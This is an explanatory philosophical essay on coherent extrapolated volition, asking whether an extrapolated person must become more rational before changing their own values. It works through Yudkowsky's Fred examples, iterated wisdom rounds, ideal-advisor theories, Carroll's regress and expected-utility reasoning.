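# Whether Ideal Rationality Must Come Before Self-Modification in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

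## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and the question of what comes first

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at if its builders could give it any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The AI would work out what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act on that rather than simply doing what they ask for now. The builders would create a system to discover which goals people would want on reflection, instead of having to choose a moral theory and program it in, as Tarleton (2010) explained in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper with the same main title.

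Few people now treat CEV as a plan for the next AI system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, advises against using it for a first advanced AI and suggests that a project might agree on it for a second. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as a historical precursor and declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. But the proposal raises a problem that remains even if no one ever builds it. It improves a person in several ways at once, and the improvements seem to depend on one another. Someone with all the facts can still reason badly about them, and learning to reason better already changes the person.

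### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's opening example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help Fred much by giving him box A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. Fred would have picked B had he known where the diamond was, and he will predictably regret A when he opens it.

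The helper has in effect imagined a second Fred, who differs from the first by a single fact, and followed the second Fred's choice. The second Fred is an extrapolated self, meaning a hypothetical improved version of a person. CEV uses the wishes of such selves.

Extrapolation is harder when Fred lacks more than a single fact. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need whole disciplines of background knowledge, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. This education would take years, and different possible Freds would end up writing different code. Yudkowsky calls the gap between such an extrapolated Fred and the present one "distance". It is short if the present Fred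 would readily agree with the extrapolated Fred's wish once someone explained it, medium if he would first need long education and argument, and long if he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky defines CEV as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the phrase to include thinking smarter, meaning straightforward enlargements of a person's existing mental processes, such as more neurons.

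Yudkowsky uses a harder example to illustrate being more the person one wished to be. Fred now plans to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts other people. An AI able to read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to be free of his hatred one day. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred repudiates the plan and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

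The rest of the definition concerns how people influence one another and how the wishes of many people combine; the AI acts only where those wishes agree. The question of what comes first arises even for a single person, such as Fred.

### Three directions of improvement

Arbital later restated the individual part of the proposal as three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which covers self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. A companion entry, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, presents the same three directions as an account of what "right" means.

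Sorting these improvements by what they change makes it easier to ask about their order. A knowledge improvement gives a person more facts or evidence without changing how they reason. A rationality improvement changes how they weigh evidence, draw inferences or choose means to ends. For now, self-modification means any change to one's own ways of thinking or wanting.

| Direction | Arbital's example | What changes |
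|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade | Knowledge |
| More consideration of arguments | Someone set on revenge sits through a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations | Rationality, mostly |
| More self-knowledge and self-control | A campaigner against green shoes sees a printout of their own emotions and finds bitterness there | Knowledge of oneself, then self-modification |

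The fit is loose in the second and third rows. An argument that a person has never heard is new information, and hearing it need not alter how they think. The second direction involves rationality because Arbital includes in it the ability to assess whether arguments are valid. According to the companion entry, this matters because the list of everything that would change a person's mind might include patterns of rotating pixels that in effect hack the brain. Somebody or something has to separate good arguments from mere influences, and a person with poor judgement may not be able to.

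The third direction combines two changes, one much more significant than the other. The printout gives the campaigner a fact about themselves, which is comparable to a fact about a refrigerator. Self-control is the more significant change because it affects which impulses a person acts on, and Arbital concedes that this leaves open which parts of the self should control which others.

Oddly, the 2004 definition has no clause about good reasoning, though a mind with more neurons and more time to think may only get better at rationalizing. Later writers tend to add the word "rational". *Position* (2026), which advocates aligning AI with human aspirations, describes CEV as what humanity would want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. It argues that the phrases about knowing more and thinking faster already presuppose accuracy and competence. That seems right about the AI doing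 the extrapolating, since an AI that predicts Fred badly will get his volition wrong. Whether Fred himself has to become accurate and competent, and at what stage, is a separate question.

### Idealised selves and extrapolated selves

The phrase "ideal rationality" can mislead here, because there are two ways to specify an improved person. crazy88 and a co-author distinguished them in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post. An idealised agent is a version of someone with certain properties, such as logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought, and there is no need to specify how they acquired them. An extrapolated agent is what someone would be like after certain changes or experiences, so CEV uses extrapolated agents, which need not be ideal in any respect.

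Whether order can matter depends on whether Fred is idealised or extrapolated. An idealised Fred has full information and flawless reasoning together, so it makes no sense to ask which he got first. An extrapolated Fred changes in steps. If he learns the facts while still a poor reasoner, he may form convictions that later training does not dislodge, and so end up with different convictions than if the training had come first.

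Usage varies. LessWrong's reference entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes the AI as predicting what an "idealized version of us" would want. Yudkowsky, commenting under crazy88's post, doubted that either notion was sufficient as defined there. He wrote that a predictively accurate model of a human being would be a messy structure, and that making a single surgical change and running it forward, or supposing infinite knowledge, would not be enough to get coherent advice out of it.

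Still, Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes the target as the result of a series of operations on a mind: inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. These operations happen in some sequence, and he remarked in passing on their order of evaluation.

### An older idea in philosophy

For more than a century before CEV, philosophers had been defining a person's good in terms of what an improved version of that person would want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) recounts that Mill helped to inspire the approach with his test of what people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both options, and that Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi, Rawls and Railton are among those who developed or endorsed versions of it. The motive is the same as in the example of Fred's boxes, that what people actually want can fail to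 benefit them. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart, for example, without knowing that they are incompatible. The improved self usually acts as an adviser because its own needs differ from those of the person it advises. Somebody who already knows every cinema's programme has no wish to look up the times, but the fact remains that the person they are advising should. Rosati (1995) named these accounts "Ideal Advisor" theories, and they have drawn objections that also bear on CEV. They differ over what the improvement consists of. Sidgwick and Railton require full or perfect information, while Brandt requires only established facts (Murphy 1999). Railton also requires freedom from cognitive error and from lapses in choosing means to ends (Loeb 1995). Brandt's definition is the closest of these to extrapolation because, on Velleman's (1988) account, it counts desires as rational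 if a person would have them after a certain treatment.

This literature thus treats information and reasoning ability as separate. In *Moderate Idealization*, Vallier explicitly describes them as two things that a theorist can upgrade, each to a greater or lesser degree. A theorist who defines an adviser by its properties only has to specify how far to upgrade each, but CEV has to carry out the upgrades on a model of a particular person, starting from where that person is now.

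### The puzzle

The difficulty can be put in five steps.

1. Facts given to a biased mind may be misused, so a knowledge improvement may fail to improve the person's wishes.
2. So the person should become more rational before receiving the facts.
3. But becoming more rational is a change in how one thinks, and that is self-modification.
4. So self-modification has to come first.
5. But a self that is not yet wise or well informed may modify itself badly. It ought to have knowledge and good judgement before it starts, which leads back to step 1.

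Yudkowsky gives a case for step 1 in which Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls a volition like this muddled. Telling this Fred where the diamond is will not help, because he would mishandle the information. This is an extreme form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an Alignment Forum essay by a researcher who had studied the brain basis of cognitive biases, argues that the bias operates at several stages of thought and so compounds when the thinking is complex. Working out what one wants for the future of the world is among the most complex thinking a person can do.

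One reply to step 1 is a procedure that Yudkowsky sketched in the comment under crazy88's post. The AI separates a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own and runs the decision again. Fred cannot dismiss the fact, because the AI writes it directly into the model. This probably works for a diamond in a box. It works less well when the person must still reason from the new beliefs to a conclusion, because a bias that acts at several stages can remain after it is removed from one. The procedure also assumes that values and beliefs can be cleanly separated in a human mind.

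The case for step 5 is equally simple. Arbital gives the example of a pill that makes whoever takes it think murder is right, and points out that this change of opinion is not a reason to take the pill. A person choosing how to alter themselves has only their present judgement to tell a good alteration from one like the pill's.

### Two senses of self-modification

Much of the puzzle's force comes from the ambiguity of "self-modification". In the broad sense, it is any change to one's own ways of thinking or wanting, such as learning to ask how rare a disease is before panicking over a positive test. In the narrow sense, it is a chosen change to one's values or character, as when Fred decides to rid himself of hatred.

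Step 3 is true only in the broad sense, because a person can learn to read test results properly without deciding what to care about. Step 5 is alarming mainly in the narrow sense, because the frightening mistakes are those in which people change their own values and then don't want to change them back.

Step 4 poses no problem if the broad sense is used throughout, since it then says only that the person's reasoning should improve before the facts arrive, and that this improvement is itself a change. If the narrow sense is used instead, step 4 does not follow, because nothing in the argument shows that values must change before reasoning does. The puzzle is strongest when the meaning shifts from broad to narrow between step 3 and step 5. A person then seems to need good judgement before they can safely change themselves, and to need to change themselves before they can have good judgement.

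Separating the senses reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. A change that affects only reasoning can still be for the worse, and whoever selects it must already have some idea of what better reasoning is. It also matters who selects the changes. In the 2004 essay, the upgrades are things that "we reached in and performed" on a mind, so a foolish Fred has no chance to choose badly. The quality of the upgrades depends instead on the initial dynamic, the first procedure the programmers write for working out an extrapolated self. Arbital's version gives people better "self-control or self-modification ability", so Fred makes at least some of the choices himself.

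Yudkowsky suggests that if self-modification were routine, we would regard the regret Fred predictably feels after changing himself much as we regard his regret on learning about box B. The comparison is less secure than it looks, because regret after self-modification depends on which modification took place. The diamond is in only one place, so anyone who learns where it is regrets the same mistake. But a Fred who reduced his hatred would be horrified that he had planned to kill Steve, while a Fred who increased it might be sorry that he ever hesitated.

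Better reasoning doesn't settle the matter for Fred either. Suppose the AI corrects only his reasoning, so he can no longer believe his own story that Steve hurts people. He still hates Steve, plans to kill him, and holds the principle that hatred never justifies killing. He can restore consistency by giving up either the plan or the principle. Yudkowsky's Fred gives up the plan because he also wishes to be a man who does not hate, which is a wish about his character.

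## What the original proposal says about the order of improvements

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to be rid of hatred partly because he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, but no such beings exist. The AI examines how the wish would change as Fred matures, and finds that it deepens even after he realises that the celestial beings are a myth. Here the AI tests the wish against better knowledge before relying on it to change Fred's character. Yudkowsky doesn't comment on this order, or say what the AI should do with a wish that disappears when the person stops believing the myth behind it. But when a correspondent asked him about wisdom, he deliberately chose a similar order.

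### Asking about wisdom in rounds

The correspondent, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare few, and that most people might come to share it once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement of wisdom. This could be circular, because greater wisdom would also improve that judgement. He answered that the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive" but can "iterate into a steady state".

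"Order of evaluation" is a programmer's term for the sequence in which a computation works out its parts. Yudkowsky illustrates the forbidden kind of recursion with a made-up word. Nobody can ask what definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, because they would need the definition before they could start. Iteration starts from something already available:

1. Give the model of Fred more knowledge and faster thought, and ask him what wisdom is. His answer is wisdom-1.
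2. Make Fred wiser by the standard of wisdom-1, and ask him again. His answer is wisdom-2.
3. Carry on in the same way, keeping track of how far Fred has moved from where he began, until another round changes nothing.

Let *F*₀ be Fred after he has learned more and thought faster, let *W*(*F*) be what a given Fred calls wisdom, and let *U*(*F*, *w*) be that Fred made wiser by standard *w*. The rounds are *w*₁ = *W*(*F*₀), *F*₁ = *U*(*F*₀, *w*₁), *w*₂ = *W*(*F*₁), and so on. Each step uses only the results of earlier steps. The flongy version would be the single equation *w* = *W*(*U*(*F*₀, *w*)). Because *w* appears on both sides, the equation may have no solution or several, and it gives the AI no starting point.

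Suppose Fred at first thinks a wise man never changes his mind. After learning how often such men have led his people into famine, he says that a wise man changes his mind when the evidence changes. The AI makes him more like the man he describes and asks again, and he adds that a wise man also knows which questions evidence cannot settle. If the next round changes neither Fred nor his answer, he has reached a steady state. Yudkowsky gives no argument that real people would reach one. Reaching one would not be enough either, since the later post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* treats a "nasty convergence" as something designers must work to avoid.

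Later descriptions seem to contradict the ban on recursion. LessWrong's reference entry describes the AI as recursively iterating its prediction, and Arbital lists recursion among the reasons CEV is a difficult target. The disagreement is probably only about wording. Programmers call a procedure recursive if it calls itself, which is harmless if the procedure has a definite starting case. For Yudkowsky, the starting case is the current self. He compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain from its foothills, and says that the volition at the top cannot serve as a skyhook to lift the climber.

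So knowing more and thinking faster come before the first judgement of wisdom, and becoming wiser comes after it. This order is sensible because the AI can tell Fred where a diamond is without first settling what wisdom is. But the first step still needs some judgement, because somebody has to decide which facts Fred learns and how the AI explains them. Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden, and suggests that engineers might have to teach an AI what people mean by it instead of defining it.

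Yudkowsky also says explicitly that the AI should determine whether Fred wants a desire included before it determines what Fred's extrapolated volition wants, because a person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want it to. He doesn't say whether the present Fred or a better-informed Fred decides what to include. The present Fred might include his hatred of Steve because he mistakes it for a sense of justice, while a Fred who could see his own motives might leave it out. Elsewhere Yudkowsky remarks that we may want things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more and thought faster. That suggests the better-informed Fred should decide, in which case Fred also has to learn some things before he chooses which desires to include.

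### Spread, muddle and distance

Every round takes the extrapolated Fred further from the real one. Yudkowsky proposes three quantities to track the process, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can forecast. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is the gap in understanding between the present Fred and the extrapolated one, and it also depends on how firm the steps between them were. Yudkowsky's example of great distance is a future humanity that will very probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive today could understand.

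Yudkowsky uses the cheesecake example to argue that distance should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". A forecast of this kind is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsidered his rules for how much influence a volition should have. He moved them out of the AI's first procedure and treated them as features that people might eventually choose for the world, so it is unclear how much the cheesecake rule would restrain the first extrapolation.

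Spread gives a reason to leave changes of character until late, though Yudkowsky does not draw this conclusion. He observes that a person who is unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into hundreds or millions of other decisions. If the AI changes such a person's character early, every later step has to follow many different versions of them. This reason does not apply when the person's wish is definite. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. For that person, an early change of character would make the rest of the extrapolation easier to predict.

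Distance also leads Yudkowsky to consider extrapolating in stages. He imagines agreeing terms with programmers whose values he detests, each side hoping that extrapolation will correct the other. He thinks they could agree to extrapolate only to medium distance, where people can still understand their extrapolated selves, and let those selves decide whether to trust anything more distant. He could accept handing the world to a volition he couldn't understand, but only if he could understand the reason for doing so.

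None of the three quantities measures how well Fred reasons. A demagogue who persuades him by easy steps may leave him with a firm, consistent opinion that his earlier self would readily have accepted, so spread, muddle and distance would all be low. An AI could use these measures to see how far it had moved Fred, but would need something else to see whether he had improved.

### The first procedure and its successors

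The programmers face the same problem of where to begin, because they have to write the initial dynamic before there is an extrapolated self to consult. Yudkowsky accepts this. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, so the initial dynamic only has to be satisfactory. It must be well defined as engineering and good enough to answer very complex questions, including what procedure people would prefer in its place. Programmers could tinker with it for years, and it could improve itself in obvious ways before rewriting itself entirely.

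Yudkowsky compares this to an AI just clever enough to improve its own code. The comparison supports the idea that a process can start from something mediocre and get better. It helps less with choosing the direction of improvement, because a programmer can time code or test it for errors, but nobody has a comparable test for a procedure that works out what people would want.

He also concedes that the starting point may decide the outcome. Different satisfactory definitions of volition might settle into different attractors, meaning end points that each count as best by their own standard, or they might all converge on much the same one. A CEV could survey the possibilities and see whether one stood out. If several remained, Yudkowsky would not mind, provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a mailing-list post from 2005, took up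 the case of several attractors and proposed a modified method. ("Collective volition" was an early name for CEV.)

Yudkowsky's tolerance of multiple outcomes is reasonable if all the attractors are pleasant. He never promised that every order of improvements would lead to the same result. Two programmers could apply the same improvements in different orders and each produce a stable extrapolated Fred, and the proposal would give them no way to say which was right. *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an Alignment Forum essay, asks what makes a starting point viable, what makes a procedure reasonable, and on what basis anyone decides. Yudkowsky's answers are to start from the present self, use whatever procedure the programmers can get to work, and rely on their judgement until an extrapolated humanity can correct it.

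Yudkowsky says an initial dynamic should not begin with irreversible steps already taken. This is why he extrapolates humanity collectively. A collective procedure can later give power to individuals, but individuals acting separately could not rewrite the whole arrangement. Although he applies this principle only to rules, it would also help order the changes to Fred by putting reversible ones first. The AI can usually withdraw or correct a fact, but if Fred lost all his compassion, he might not want it back.

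Yudkowsky mentions an "order-of-evaluation problem", but it concerns the AI's predictions, not which improvement Fred should get first. The AI looks ahead to see whether people's present choices threaten things they will later value. Its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future, so it has to predict a world that depends on its prediction. Yudkowsky was still working out how to stop this from becoming an infinite recursion. Arbital gives a related reason for not simply asking an AI what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, namely that the AI would affect the answer.

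### Two permitted orders and a judge

The clearest sign that Yudkowsky expected order to matter is his answer to a question about what happens when people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. The AI would first try to extrapolate far enough for medium-distance wishes to agree with one another without running into long-distance vetoes. If it couldn't, it would fall back on one different order of evaluation. If that failed too, it would give up, because humanity apparently doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. Trying a second order would be pointless if every order gave the same result, so the fallback assumes that order can affect the result.

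Yudkowsky limits the search on purpose. The AI may vary how far it extrapolates and may choose between two orders, but it may not try every order. Otherwise it could keep rearranging the procedure until it found agreement by luck. Four improvements can be ordered in 24 ways, and five in 120. When discussing how many attempts programmers should get at the whole design, Yudkowsky says that three tries give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). By the same arithmetic, a choice between two orders gives one bit, and a choice among 24 gives about 4.6. Arbital later adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

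Yudkowsky doesn't name the two orders, and he may have meant the order of the AI's questions more than the order of Fred's improvements. Either way, the AI would choose between the two orders by whether people's wishes agree, and agreement is weak evidence of good reasoning. If everybody shares a bias, an order that leaves the bias in place may produce more agreement than one that removes it.

Yudkowsky adds a check from outside the procedure. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He was not sure that a finished theory would need one, and he saw a danger in it, since an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Last Judge is an ordinary person of the present, so the final decision would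 be made by someone who has had none of the improvements.

Arbital describes an alternative in which the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors vote on the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI removes the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power, and the contributors' extrapolated selves vote again. A second rejection ends the attempt. These judges have been improved by the same procedure they are judging, so if it applies the improvements in a bad order, they share the resulting fault. The Last Judge is independent of the procedure but, without the improvements, may be too ignorant to assess its result.

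### Extrapolating once

Six years after the original essay, Tarleton described CEV more simply, as intending that "our volition be extrapolated once and acted on". The first extrapolation could produce a set of goals that people would willingly give to a superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter focused on the word "once". The commenter thought that arguments about idealised advisers go wrong when an evaluation depends on future experiences that themselves depend on the evaluation, and that extrapolating only once avoids this circularity.

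It does break that loop, but "once" could mean one complete run of the procedure, with as many rounds about wisdom inside it as necessary, after which the AI acts. This reading keeps most of Yudkowsky's iteration. The essay also lets humanity's first extrapolated volition write its own successor, which is close to what Tarleton describes. "Once" could also mean that Fred gets each improvement a single time.

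With a single pass in this stronger sense, the Fred who first thought that wise men never change their minds would come to respect evidence, but would have no chance to revise that answer as a wiser man. The AI could not tell whether it had reached a steady state, because it would need at least one more round for comparison. Order would also matter more, since no later round could correct a distortion from an early step. But the result would stay closer to the present Fred and be easier to explain to him, and errors would have fewer steps in which to build up.

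The commenter also suggested fixing the standards in advance. A person might choose a weighted average of long life, happiness, children and influence, have the AI score simulated lives by it, and pick one from the top ten. Another reader objected that anyone who already had such a well-defined measure wouldn't need extrapolation. The objection is strong, because with a fixed standard the outcome ultimately depends on the same judgement that the procedure was meant to improve. The commenter allowed people to adjust the criteria and repeat the exercise, which makes the process iterative again.

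Yudkowsky seems to have had a more continuous process in mind in 2004. In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to the SL4 mailing list that June, he rejected the idea that the volition is data for the AI to consult, and described the AI as a process that "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". The essay also promises that if people scream, the rules change, and that if they would predictably scream later, the rules change now. An AI that reads off a set of goals once and then pursues them can keep that promise only if those goals include being open to correction.

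### Where better reasoning fits

Yudkowsky therefore gives Fred knowledge and faster thought before asking him about wisdom. The essay is much less clear about when Fred's reasoning improves. Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" counts thinking smarter as part of thinking faster, but extra neurons would not necessarily correct a reasoning process that was already biased.

The outside upgrades don't settle whether rationality must come first. Yudkowsky wants the AI's question about Fred to be one of simple fact, which an intelligence that updates its beliefs properly on evidence can answer without being wise. Hibbard's *SIAI CV critique* (2005) went further and argued that extrapolation belongs entirely to the theory of intelligence, since prediction is essentially what intelligence does. On either view the good reasoning is the AI's, so if Fred would spend a year of extra thinking on rationalising, an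 excellent forecaster will predict that he rationalises.

*Position* holds that people can check accuracy and competence against the outside world today, which they can't do with CEV's output. This offers a partial test of whether an upgrade has made Fred reason better. An upgrade passes if it makes him better at guessing which box holds the diamond. It is harder to see what his reasoning could be checked against when he is weighing an argument about whom he ought to care for.

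Yudkowsky's examples put correcting a bias under two different headings. When he lists the causes of disagreement between people, he includes poor solutions to cognitive problems under thinking faster, but he deals with Fred's rationalisation about Steve under being more the person one wished to be. If correcting a bias is part of thinking faster, it can happen before anyone asks Fred about wisdom, but the programmers have to supply the standard of good reasoning. Fred can supply the standard himself if the correction is part of becoming the person he wished to be, but only after he has taken in all the new facts with his old biases.

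## Whether defining a more rational self is circular

Fred or the programmers must supply a standard of good reasoning, and whoever does so seems to need one already. This complaint has at least three versions, which are easy to confuse. The procedural version is that a person must already be rational to make himself more rational. The definitional version is that "rational" just means whatever a rational self would endorse, which doesn't tell anyone what to build. The evaluative version is that being rational involves choosing good means to one's ends, but the extrapolation was supposed to find Fred's ends.

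### The Tortoise's demand

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* illustrates the procedural worry. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still declines, because he has not yet granted that the three premises together lead to the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth premise to cover that step, but the same problem recurs with every premise he adds.

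The Tortoise accepts both *P* and *P* → *Q* but will not infer *Q*. Adding (*P* and (*P* → *Q*)) → *Q* gives him another premise, but he still has to infer *Q*. The usual moral is that inferring is something a mind does, which no extra belief can replace.

This limits how far facts can come first, because adding knowledge cannot create rationality in a mind that has none. If Fred had no habit of following an argument, a complete textbook of logic would only give him more sentences to agree with. But Carroll's regress doesn't show that *ideal* rationality must come first. Fred is a hunter who follows tracks, notices when a spear is too short and looks for things where he left them, so he already has working habits of inference. The procedural circle depends on using "already rational" to describe both Fred and a flawless reasoner.

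A person can also use modest reasoning habits to test better ones. Suppose Fred can count but not multiply, and someone teaches him that seven rows of eight make 56. He can lay out pebbles and count them. After enough successes, he can trust multiplication for herds too large to count, although he could never have invented it. This works as long as he accepts the result of the test. The Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B would reject the test, because he would need the faulty habit itself to detect the fault.

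CEV also avoids the problem for that Fred because the AI upgrades him from outside. He doesn't need to be a good reasoner for this to work, just as a patient doesn't need to be a good surgeon. The AI and its programmers do need working habits of inference, but so does everyone who tries to do anything, so Carroll's regress is not an objection to CEV in particular.

The outside upgrade therefore removes the procedural circle, but the programmers must still define "more rational" in computable terms. In his comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky compares this task to writing a chess program. In his example, a philosophy undergraduate advises the programmer to have it make good moves, meaning wise and highly informed ones that will not later turn out to be bad. This advice is true but useless, because the programmer needs a computable test for a won position. With that test, a program can search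 through possible moves and replies for a way to reach such a position. The search would play perfect chess given unlimited computing power, and with less power the programmer can try to approximate it.

It is much harder to say what counts as success in reasoning generally than in chess, where the goal is checkmate. The operations that Yudkowsky thinks sound computable are close to Arbital's three directions, and none of them directly corrects a bias. If the programmers use only these operations, Fred has to notice his bias through his new self-knowledge and choose to remove it, so his own habits of inference again affect the result.

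### Standards that approve of themselves

Some respectable definitions come close to being circular. The economist John Harsanyi, whom crazy88 quotes, defined what a person rationally wants partly in terms of "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Anyone who doesn't yet know what rational choice is cannot use that clause. Arbital uses conditions we would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. If that means conditions we would endorse once we can judge arguments properly, this definition is circular too.

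This is the "flongy" problem again, since far too many standards satisfy such a definition. A Fred who already reasoned by them would endorse them. One is "believe whatever the oldest man in the camp believes", provided that the oldest man believes in that standard. Arbital's extreme example for morality is to pick whichever procedure for determining rightness leads to the most paperclips after you adopt it. An agent that cared only about paperclips would be satisfied with that procedure. Self-approval is still a useful filter, because a standard that Fred would reject as soon as he reasoned by it has a serious problem. But passing the filter is very weak evidence that a standard is good.

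The programmers can escape the circle by setting a minimal standard themselves, without asking any version of Fred to approve it. They might require that his beliefs not contradict one another, that his degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, and that his preferences not form a cycle. For example, Fred might prefer a spear to an axe, an axe to a bow and a bow to a spear, and be willing to pay one shell for each trade he likes. Starting with a spear, he would pay for a bow, then an axe, then the original spear, and end up with three fewer shells.

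A thin standard can identify an inconsistency in Fred's preferences without determining how to fix it. Reversing any one of his three preferences gives a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different tool at the top. Likewise, the Fred who plans to murder Steve can become consistent by giving up either his plan or his principle. Arbital accepts the general point that consistency and probability theory won't produce good values on their own, holding that an agent devoted to paperclips need not be making any cognitive error. This limitation is an advantage for the question of order, because the programmers can impose a thin standard early without deciding what Fred should care about.

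They will be tempted to add more, such as calm, empathy and a vivid imagination, but with each addition they make a decision on Fred's behalf. It isn't obvious that he should think about Steve when calm rather than angry, since people notice some injustices only when they are angry. Even consistency is not entirely neutral. Fred might prefer a few principles that clash in rare cases to a tidy system that would require him to abandon his brother. If his beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false, and if his preferences are circular, he can lose shells for nothing. A clash between moral principles need not involve a false belief or a pointless loss, so it gives the AI less reason to let consistency override everything else he values.

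Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, bases the standard on the person instead. In her two-tier test, what an idealised Fred would want for the actual Fred counts only if the actual Fred, under "ordinary optimal conditions", would care about the results of idealising him in that way. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains these as conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The test is not circular, because nobody has to know what an ideal Fred would be like to recognise those conditions.

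The test also implies that Fred first rests and gets the available information, then considers the larger programme of improvement, and undergoes it only if he would care about its results. This gives him a reason to accept the outcome that he would not have for accepting a rule written by strangers. But even when rested and informed, Fred can be wrong about how to reason. If he calmly trusts the oldest man in the camp, he may approve of training that makes him trust the man even more. The training need not make him inconsistent, but comparing where the old man said the deer would be with where the hunters found them could show that it was a mistake.

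The two ways of anchoring the standard seem to suit different improvements. When Fred's reasoning can be tested against evidence, the programmers can defend a standard he hasn't approved by showing him that it makes better predictions. They can't do this for a change of character, so his approval matters much more there. He could also give it in small steps, with each slightly improved Fred approving the next. No single step would then be alien to the person taking it, though a long enough series could still add up to a change that the first Fred would have refused.

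Arbital also blocks self-approval by tying the meaning of "right" to the mind a person has at a given moment. It compares moral judgement to counting apples. People miscount, but they are attempting a definite procedure, and a pill that altered how many apples they saw would not alter how many there were. On this view, a more rational Fred would be one who follows his present procedure without mistakes, and the approval of a Fred who had taken a pill would be irrelevant. But that procedure is hard to find. We can identify miscounted apples because we know arithmetic, but we have no comparable standard for judging whether Fred's hatred of Steve is a mistake. A formal result on inferring values from behaviour suggests that watching what he does will not supply one.

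### Good means to unknown ends

The evaluative circle looks most serious in definitions like Railton's, on which the adviser makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. One common measure of a decision is regret, the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. Calculating regret requires a scale of value, and the builders of CEV cannot take that scale from Fred's extrapolated volition, since they wanted a rational Fred to help them find that volition.

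Separating the rule for choosing actions from the preferences it serves removes much of the difficulty. The standard rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*), where *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s* of the world and *U*(*a*, *s*) measures how good the result of the action would be in that state. The rule leaves *U* unspecified, so a programmer can write it, and test whether a program follows it, without knowing what anyone wants, just as one can write a route planner without knowing where the driver is going.

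Some of rationality does not depend on a person's ends. Suppose Fred finds a mushroom and, on the evidence, gives it a 5 per cent chance of being poisonous. What he wants should not affect that probability, but it does affect whether he should eat the mushroom, even when the evidence and the probability stay the same. Let leaving it be worth 0 and being poisoned be worth −100. If Fred has just dined and a safe mushroom is worth 1 to him, eating it has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so he should leave it. If he is starving and a safe mushroom is worth 30, the expected value is 28.5 − 5 = 23.5, so he should eat it.

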